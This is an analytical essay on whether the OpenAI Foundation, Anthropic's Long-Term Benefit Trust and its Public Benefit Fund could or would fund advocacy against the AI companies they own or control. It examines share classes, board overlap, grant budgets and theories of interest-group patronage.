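# Can foundations that own or control AI developers fund advocacy against them?

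## Control, money and advocacy: the distinctions the question needs

Some companies have a charity as their main owner. Typically a founder gives shares to a foundation, which keeps them, sometimes for generations, and spends the dividends on research, schools or hospitals. Two leading AI developers have adopted versions of this arrangement. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and owns roughly a quarter of it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and a new Public Benefit Fund is to receive 5% of the shares. The stated purpose of all three bodies is to benefit the public. The public may at times need protection from the companies, and someone has to pay the researchers, campaigners, lawyers and lobbyists who provide it. Could a body that owns or controls an AI developer fund work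 that would cost the developer money, and would it?

### Why opposition needs a patron

Who pays for advocacy matters because people who share an interest often fail to act on it. The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work voluntarily for a common goal, even when they all agree on it and would all gain. One member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and each member benefits anyway if others contribute. Small groups are more likely to act, and a large group can organise if it can coerce its members (as a union does where only members may hold the job) or offer contributors something that others cannot have.

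Suppose a safety rule would save each of 100 million people $10 and cost one company $500 million. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the company would lose. But few people would give up a weekend for a small chance of helping to win $10, while a $500 million loss gives the company a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Olson's book ends with what he called the forgotten groups, among them consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers, who share urgent interests but have no organisation to press for them.

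People whom AI might harm look a good deal like a forgotten group. Anthropic makes a related argument for its unusual structure in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It argues that the larger a company's effects on people who have no contract with it, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve them, and that AI's effects may be larger than any before. Olson left one exception to his argument. Someone who expects an enormous or infinite benefit may contribute even as one of millions, because a minute share of that benefit is worth more than their contribution. He had utopian movements in mind, but a person who believes that AI could kill everyone is in much the same position. The exception does not cover lesser harms, such as lost wages or a teenager's worsening depression.

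The political scientist Jack Walker studied how groups for causes such as clean air, peace and consumer protection were funded. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), he surveyed national membership associations in 1980 and 1981 and received usable answers from 564. He separated associations built around an occupation or industry from "citizen groups", which anyone may join. Among the citizen groups, 89% had needed outside money to start, compared with 34% of the groups from profit-making industries. Citizen groups still relied on outside money in 1980, when patrons (individuals, foundations, government agencies and other associations) supplied on average 43% of a citizen group's revenue, compared with 3% of an industry group's.

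Foundations became more important over time. They helped start 17% of the surviving citizen groups founded by 1945 and 39% of those founded later. They were also more cautious than rich individuals. Of the groups that had individual patrons, 42% had started with individuals as their only backers, while 16% of the groups that had foundation patrons had started with only foundations backing them.

Walker argues that patrons seldom support groups that do not share their general outlook. His figures for this cover only government money. Of the groups that received it, 46% wanted a larger role for government, compared with 21% of those that received none. For other patrons he relied on cases, such as Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student organisation of the 1960s that drew most of its income from grants by a trade union, the United Auto Workers. When the students moved beyond what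 the union could accept, it stopped its grants, and the organisation's staff and central office collapsed almost at once.

Walker could survey only groups that still existed in 1980, and he left out public interest law firms and university research centres, two of the likeliest recipients of the kind of money at issue here. Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, surveyed the founders of public interest groups and rejected any strong version of his thesis. They found that most such groups form because an independent organiser decides to start one, often after a specific event, and not at a patron's request. The two findings are compatible, because an organiser can start a group independently and still need a foundation's money to hire staff. Together they suggest that a patron who refuses to fund a critical group will not usually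 prevent it from forming, but may well limit how large it grows and how long it lasts.

In principle, the richest patron available to critics of AI is the OpenAI Foundation, whose fortune consists of a stake in one of the companies they might criticize. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants that year at about $41 million, or 0.025% of the holding. The holding makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

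### Votes and economic rights

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote at shareholders' meetings, most importantly in electing directors. It also gives the owner economic rights to dividends and to the proceeds from selling the share. In a company with a single class of shares, someone with 10% of the shares has 10% of the votes and receives 10% of the dividends.

A company can separate economic rights from votes by issuing several classes of share with different terms. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing, set out in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with US regulators in October, takes this separation unusually far. The plan has five classes of share, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Among them, Class A is for public investors and carries economic rights and one vote per share. Class N, mainly for business partners, generally has no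 vote. Class E, for employees, has votes on limited matters and no economic rights. The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company of their own. That share has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. An investor who bought every Class A share would be entitled to nearly all the profits but would still lose such a vote to the co-founders' company, 49.9% to 50.1%.

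The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the remaining class, Class T, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. Voting control here means that power, regardless of the share of profits that comes with it. By this definition, the trust has voting control of Anthropic and the founders do not, despite their 50.1%, because they vote only on the other directors and general shareholder business. The definition may overstate the trust's power, though, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

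### Four arrangements

A public-purpose body can hold votes in an AI developer, economic rights in it, both, or neither. These four positions differ in how much the body could spend on critics and what it would lose if the critics won.

The OpenAI Foundation has both control and money. Its board stayed in charge of the business after an October 2025 agreement with regulators, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26%. The Foundation is the body best able to pay for a campaign against OpenAI, but it also has the most to lose from one. If a campaign reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion on paper, on top of what it spent on the campaign.

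Anthropic's trust has control but little or no financial stake. The trust's designers described the financial claim attached to its shares as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and NDTV Profit reports that the shares carry no such claim under the listing plan. A $10 billion fall in Anthropic's value would therefore cost the trust little or nothing, but the trust's shares also bring in no income to fund grants.

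Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the closest example of a financial stake without votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* adds that the plan needs stockholders' approval and that Anthropic has not yet disclosed how it will govern the fund. The same $10 billion fall would cost the fund $500 million. Its 5% could not control Anthropic even if every share carried a vote, because the trust elects most of the board and the founders outvote everyone else. Unlike a foundation that owns a company, this fund would belong to the company, so a manager who funded advocacy against Anthropic would be spending the money of an entity that Anthropic owns.

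In the last position, a foundation has a diversified portfolio and neither control of an AI developer nor a large stake in one. The Ford Foundation, for example, began with shares in the Ford Motor Company, sold the last of them in the 1970s and now spreads its money across many investments. Such a foundation may well own a small part of an AI company through an index fund, but its finances would barely change if the company did badly. Because it cannot appoint the company's directors and has little money at stake, it is a useful comparison for foundations in the other three positions.

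### What counts as adverse advocacy

Adverse advocacy here means paid-for research, campaigning, litigation or lobbying that would, if it succeeded, lower the profits or value of the company that the funder owns or controls. The funder's motives are irrelevant to this definition, and so is the tone of the work, because a polite technical study can cost a company more than a rude advertisement. A diversified foundation can fund the same work at no risk to itself, but that is not adverse advocacy because the foundation has no such company.

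The forms of adverse advocacy run roughly from indirect to direct. Suppose there is a concern that heavy chatbot use worsens teenagers' mental health, and the owner of a chatbot company pays for each of the following.

1. Research that may embarrass the firm. A university team measures what happens to teenagers who use chatbots for hours a day. Nobody knows at the time of the grant whether the result will hurt, so the test is whether the researchers are free to look and to publish.
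2. Public campaigns. A parents' organisation buys advertising and urges families to limit use.
3. Litigation support. The owner pays for lawyers or expert witnesses for families who sue over the harm.
4. Lobbying for rules that bind a whole industry, such as compulsory age checks on every chatbot.
5. Action aimed at the owned firm itself: a campaign or lawsuit that names it, or a complaint to its regulator.

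The order is rough, and the fourth item is easy to misjudge. A rule that binds every chatbot company costs the owned firm and its rivals money, but a large firm may benefit overall if smaller ones cannot afford to comply. An owner that supports regulation may therefore be acting for or against its company's interest, depending on the details of the rule. Safety research is similarly ambiguous. A worthwhile study may also raise the company's value by helping engineers build a product that customers trust, so a grant for it is weak evidence that the owner is willing to take a loss.

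Lobbying is also narrower than advocacy. In US tax law, it means an attempt to influence specific legislation, either directly or by urging the public to act. Most research and litigation, and much campaigning, fall outside that definition. The distinction matters because the legal limits on charities are strictest for lobbying. Anthropic has separately said that none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving, which would rule out item 4 but leave the status of the other items open.

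### Changing the firm from inside

A body with voting control can also act on its worries by choosing directors who will tell the executives to delay a product or spend more on safety. The Anthropic trust, for instance, cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the supervising directors. Such decisions can cost a company as much as any campaign against it. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns prospective investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. These decisions are governance rather than adverse advocacy, because no outsider receives money or gains independence from the company.

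A foundation that controls an AI developer can use that control in place of some advocacy against the company, but not all of it. When the company alone causes a harm and its directors know about it, the foundation can instruct the company to stop and seems to have no need to fund critics. Control is much less effective against harms that come from the industry as a whole. A board's instruction binds only its own firm, so that firm bears the full burden of restraint while its rivals remain free to carry on, and the public may benefit little. Only a law, or pressure on all the firms together, avoids this problem. Directors also learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, and an outside researcher with secure funding may find what the managers missed or preferred not to mention.

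### Four questions for any case

The same four questions apply whether the firm makes insulin, chocolate or language models.

1. Did the body have money of its own? It needs funds that it can commit without asking the company each time. A large holding that it may not sell, in a company that pays no dividend, counts for less than its valuation suggests.
2. Did it control the firm? The formal answer lies in the votes. Influence can also run the other way, through people who serve both organisations: Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation.
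3. Did it fund something that could cost that firm money? This calls for an identifiable grant and a plausible route from the grantee's success to the company's loss. A mission statement about benefiting humanity does not qualify.
4. Did the funding survive the firm's displeasure?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it requires a case in which the company objected to its owner's grants. Without an objection, we can't learn what would have happened if the company had made one, and a grant that ended on schedule is not evidence of pressure. The most informative record would be a dated complaint from the company, followed by the owner's decision to renew or end the grant.

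## The OpenAI Foundation's governing documents and accounts

Judged by its assets and votes, the OpenAI Foundation could fund more advocacy against AI developers than any other body in AI, but its accounts and governing documents make that less certain. Nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, and it would have to find a buyer for them before it could use them to pay campaigners. Nearly all its directors also sit on that company's board.

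### From charity to controlling shareholder

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, made it a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders and so no owners. OpenAI (2017) included the certificate in papers for California's charity registry. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to help it expand. It kept control of the subsidiary, which capped investors' earnings and reserved any profit above the cap for the nonprofit. The nonprofit's own activities shrank at the same time, and its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News.

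In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's powers and a stake that press estimates put at about $30 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). A former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups run Not For Private Gain, which campaigns against the restructuring. The nonprofit would have had money to fund critics but no control over the company.

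Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes OpenAI's change of course to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar account in a letter to Bonta's office, writing that the nonprofit's board had decided that May to keep control after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general.

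OpenAI completed the recapitalization, a reorganisation of who owns which shares, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, which now provide much of the protection for the Foundation's position. Ten months before the deal closed, OpenAI had proposed to give up nonprofit control, although it describes that control as something it has always had.

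### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. The board can also remove them, at any time according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

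On this wording, control does not depend on the size of the Foundation's financial stake. The Foundation could sell most of its ordinary shares, give the proceeds to OpenAI's critics and still choose the company's whole board. It could also give up control, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares, or create new shares that vote on directors (with an exception for one class of stock). The Foundation must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a material cut in its Class N rights. The memorandum gives him no veto, but he could use that time to prepare a lawsuit.

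The Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, but the company's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote on removing directors, opponents of a director whom the Foundation supported would have needed Microsoft's votes and about 40 of the other 47 percentage points, or nine-tenths of all the shares outside the Foundation. The Foundation's protection weakens as it sells shares. If its stake fell to 15%, holders of 78% of the other shares could outvote it.

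Stockholders could not cancel a Foundation grant to a group campaigning against OpenAI, even if they voted out some of the company directors who had approved it. Those directors would keep their seats on the Foundation's board, which would then choose their replacements on the company's board.

### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance its public purpose against shareholders' returns. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's new directors would therefore have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation changed the default. The attorneys general obtained that change for safety and security issues, on which the directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests.

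Suppose releasing a model in March would earn OpenAI $1 billion more than releasing it in June, but the safety tests won't be finished until June. The directors cannot consider the extra $1 billion when they decide the release date. When they set a subscription price, they balance profit against other interests as usual.

Many decisions fall between these two. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and mission may well conflict. For example, OpenAI's directors could call lobbying against compulsory safety tests an ordinary commercial decision. OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the company's compliance in September.

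The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and the memorandum provides for a contract that in effect requires the committee's approval for the company's safety actions. The committee can order precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives everything its directors receive. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had met no pushback.

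The committee's full powers are harder to establish because they rest partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

The committee is nevertheless the only body through which the documents plainly allow people acting for the Foundation to impose a large loss on the company. But its orders bind only OpenAI, and the memorandum gives the committee no role in grantmaking.

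### Two boards with almost the same members

When OpenAI described the arrangement on its structure page, the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance and ensure the mission and commercial success "advance together". In July 2026 it appointed two more people, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's ten directors are now also directors of the company. Vélez and Vince each run a business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

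The attorneys general required a modest separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Within a year of the recapitalization, a second person was to serve only on the Foundation's board. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which suggests that someone already on both boards must leave the company's. But Delaware asked for at least two Foundation-only directors, including the committee's chair, and appointing a new director could meet that condition.

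As of September 2026, OpenAI had not named anyone for the second seat. The deadline was not until late October, so Not For Private Gain recorded the commitment as "to be determined", and its review does not show whether OpenAI met it. Even if one of the ten directors left the company's board to meet the commitment, eight would still serve on both boards.

If the Foundation proposed giving $50 million to a group campaigning for compulsory tests that would delay OpenAI's products, most of the directors voting on the grant would also owe duties to the company that stood to lose revenue. The memorandum provides for conflict-of-interest policies, whose details OpenAI has not disclosed, and for annual training on the directors' separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer delivers that training with outside lawyers. The memorandum does not require directors who serve on both boards to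 abstain from voting on a grant that could hurt the company.

Not For Private Gain argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company first, their power to appoint the company's board means very little and mainly protects them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover by Musk.

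The argument depends on an assumption about the directors' loyalties, and people can serve on two boards and act properly on each. Kolter's testimony counts slightly against the pessimistic view, since it indicates that at least one part of the Foundation has inconvenienced the company. But the overlap affects him less than any other director, and the two delays his committee requested are little evidence of how the other nine would vote on a grant for advocacy against the company.

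The memorandum also requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A grants officer judging a proposal to test ChatGPT could therefore ask engineers who know the system well for advice, but those engineers would be advising on research into their own employer's product. OpenAI has not published the agreement that sets the detailed terms.

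### The stake and the warrant

When the deal closed, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives.

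A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. The warrant is worth nothing at expiry if the price rises ninefold, but could be very valuable if it rises twentyfold. OpenAI has called the potential addition "significant" but has not disclosed the number of shares or the formula. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, even in its safety committee's decisions about releases.

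The new arrangement replaced the nonprofit's ordinary stake, which 2023 reports put at about 2%, and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. That right could have been worth an enormous amount if AGI had made OpenAI extremely profitable, and perhaps nothing otherwise. Outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit got a good price for it, because OpenAI has not disclosed the latest caps or the warrant's full terms.

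But ordinary shares are more useful than a claim on distant profits to a body that wants to fund work in the next few years. Taylor (2025) announced the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

### How much of the $167 billion is cash

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 gives the first official account of that path. The New York Times first described the filing on 1 December 2026. According to Slashdot's extract of the report, the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and about $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, identifies those rights as warrants.

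About a sixth of the $167 billion is therefore the estimated value of shares that the Foundation does not yet own and may never receive. The rest is also an estimate, because OpenAI's shares have no public market price, and none of the total is cash.

Grants rose in 2025 but remained small. OpenAI's filing for 2024 records $7,610,333 in grants, and in 2025 about $41 million went to more than 200 organisations. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that a single programme, the People-First AI Fund, announced $40.5 million in December 2025, which would account for almost all of that year's total.

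By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. It had $14 million at the start of 2025, so it must have found a substantial new source of cash. It may have sold shares, borrowed money or received a contribution from the company, but the reported figures do not show which.

The source of the Foundation's money affects its independence. If the Foundation sold shares to outside investors, OpenAI's executives cannot take back the proceeds. If it relies on contributions that the company decides on each year, the executives could reduce those contributions after a grant they disliked.

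The Foundation would probably have to sell much more of its equity to keep its promises. It has committed $25 billion, about 18% of its equity at the end of 2025, to health and AI resilience, without a time frame. Dividends are unlikely to supply the money soon, because OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

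California's memorandum does not prevent the Foundation from selling ordinary shares or require the company to help it find buyers. Tax law does not force the Foundation to sell shares to meet a fixed annual payout, because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*.

### What new investment does to the percentage

OpenAI's structure page gives the 26% figure only "as of" the closing. When a company issues new shares, owners who buy none end up with a smaller percentage (dilution). In early December 2026 OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report that draws on Reuters.

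OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own 5% would come from new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. The table treats each event separately and starts from 26%, although earlier funding rounds have probably already reduced that figure.

| Event | Foundation's stake afterwards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sells $20 billion of new shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation | 25.6% |
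| OpenAI covers its expected 2026 and 2027 cash use ($85 billion) with new shares at that valuation | 24.3% |
| OpenAI issues new shares that give the government 5% | 24.7% |
| The Foundation alone supplies the government's 5% | 21% |

Ordinary fundraising therefore reduces the Foundation's percentage stake slowly. It need not make the Foundation poorer, because new investors' money adds to the company's value. Giving shares to the government is different, since no money comes in to compensate the other owners.

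Changes in the company's valuation matter far more than dilution. A 25% stake in OpenAI is worth $37.5 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion than at $1.25 trillion, and that difference exceeds the Foundation's entire $25 billion commitment. Any loss that a critical grantee could plausibly cause should be compared with swings of that size, which happen anyway as investors change their minds.

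### What a stock-market listing would change

Inside Philanthropy reports that in June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public and said it had not decided when it would list. A confidential filing lets US regulators review a company's draft documents before investors see them. By September, press reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner, and in early December the company was still seeking the $20 billion from investors.

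The most practical effect of a listing for the Foundation would be that it could sell shares in small amounts without negotiating each sale with a private buyer. Companies and their bankers usually forbid large owners to sell for some months after a listing, so the money might not be available at once. Executives who wanted to stop a grant could also point to a fall in the share price after the grantee published something that embarrassed OpenAI, and use it as a rough measure of the damage.

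A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would have to consent to any cut in its Class N rights. Bankers or new investors might still press it to agree. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the appointment power and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

### Grants to critics and to policy advocacy

None of the 28 numbered paragraphs in California's memorandum mentions grants to OpenAI's critics, policy advocacy or lobbying. Delaware's published list of conditions and OpenAI's structure page do not mention them either. The closest provisions are general. The Foundation's directors must carry out its charitable purpose, and they owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public.

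This silence leaves the board free to fund critics within the limits of charity and tax law. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to ask the company before it makes a grant, although the company needs the Foundation's consent for certain decisions.

One of the conditions requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company. Still, a Foundation director who supported a costly safety rule could cite the Charter as evidence that OpenAI's mission can conflict with its commercial success.

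The Foundation is permitted to fund such advocacy, but its grants have no protections comparable to those the attorneys general secured for safety decisions. For those decisions, they secured a separate committee, a chair who stays off the company's board, access to information and a ban on considering profits. The memorandum sets aside no budget for outside scrutiny and creates no grants committee independent of the company's directors. It commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but does not commit anyone to pay outside researchers to check the results.

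The Foundation's initial priorities also leave little obvious room for campaigns. Taylor's announcement divided the $25 billion between curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience", and added that the Foundation and the company would "work in concert". Research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models could count as resilience work, but a lawsuit or lobbying campaign would be much harder to fit in. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, predicted in November 2025 that the resilience programme might avoid valuable safety research if the results could embarrass OpenAI, and might favour job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. The programme had no record to examine at the time.

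The directors' duties do not settle the matter either, because directors could vote for or against a grant to campaigners and claim in good faith to be serving the mission. One might support the grant because the public needs protection from OpenAI's products, while another might oppose it because the campaign could reduce the value of the shares that are to pay for medical research. If the board cancelled the grant after a complaint from the company, the memorandum would be of little help to the campaigners, because its only parties are OpenAI and the Attorney General.

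## Anthropic's trust and its benefit fund

The OpenAI Foundation controls a company and owns a large stake in it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has control, and the Public Benefit Fund is to have the money. The founders and about half the employees have also promised to give away stock of their own. A group campaigning for a costly safety rule could get no money from the trust and could get money from the fund only on Anthropic's terms, so it would probably have a better chance of getting a donation from a rich employee.

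### A trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a new class of stock, Class T, whose main right is to elect and remove directors. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim, whereas ordinary trustees hold property for particular people who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The trust's aim, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

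A purpose cannot sue, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to it. The trust's designers wrote in 2023 that Anthropic could do so, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company for long enough. Anthropic might therefore sue the trustees if they chose directors in order to weaken the business.

The design calls for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search for people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Short terms make it easy to replace a weak trustee, but they also let the other four drop a difficult colleague within a year.

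Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors as the company aged and raised money, and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It called the arrangement an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. For the same reason, it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which is the provision critics have disputed most. The supermajority required rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders.

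### The charge that the trust was powerless

Critics on AI safety forums suspected that this provision left the trust powerless. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be. If it was small enough, a few big investors could remove any trustees who acted against their interests, and trustees who knew this might never do so.

In December 2023, Anthropic's trust elected only one of the company's five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that even with its full powers, the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee.

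Investors had the opposite worry. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. She seems to be right about the formal powers. Directors choose the chief executive, and a trust that elects most of the directors can keep replacing them until they choose someone else.

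Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, returned to the forum debate shortly before Anthropic's listing and wrote that the company had "kinda" delivered the promised majority.

His hesitation was reasonable, because the working majority lasted less than seven weeks. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, so for at least four months the trust did not use its right to a majority. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive,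 Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The same certificate partly answered the original charge, because it contained no provision for other stockholders to override the trust and barred anyone from converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. The trust had used its power to elect directors and could not lose its stock in an ordinary vote, but outsiders still could not tell how many stockholders it would take to end that power.

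### Five classes of share

Anthropic changed its voting rights for its stock-market listing and described the new structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 and later amended. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the terms of most of the five share classes, and NDTV Profit and Mowshowitz give the terms of the employees' shares.

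| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights | How it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes | Does not convert |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None | Ends when Class F ends |
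| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | None | Ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None | No expiry date |

Each founder still in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes.

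Anthropic justifies this concentration by calling its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' votes do not depend on how much stock they own, so a founder could give away 98% of it and have the same say as before. This removes a reason to delay giving that founders have at most technology companies, where donating shares also means giving up some control.

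### Who fills the seven seats

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The remaining four seats belonged to the trust. Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings held two of them, and a third, Kreps's, was empty. Anthropic had not said who appointed Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, so loops assigned him the fourth by elimination.

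Under the new structure, the founders use their Class F share to fill every board seat that the trust does not. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) and *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) both report that the trust fills four seats and the founders three. Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in detail, agrees that the trust's directors form a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier" than the rest. Some press accounts say the trust fills three seats outright and a fourth only with a committee's consent.

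The published accounts do not settle who is right, and the answer determines whether the trust controls Anthropic. The trust has voting control if it can fill four of the seven seats alone, but it would share control with a committee if it can fill only three and must ask that committee about the fourth.

The founders also have some influence over how the board chooses its members. Under Nasdaq's rules, a company is "controlled" if one holder controls a majority of its board, and a controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

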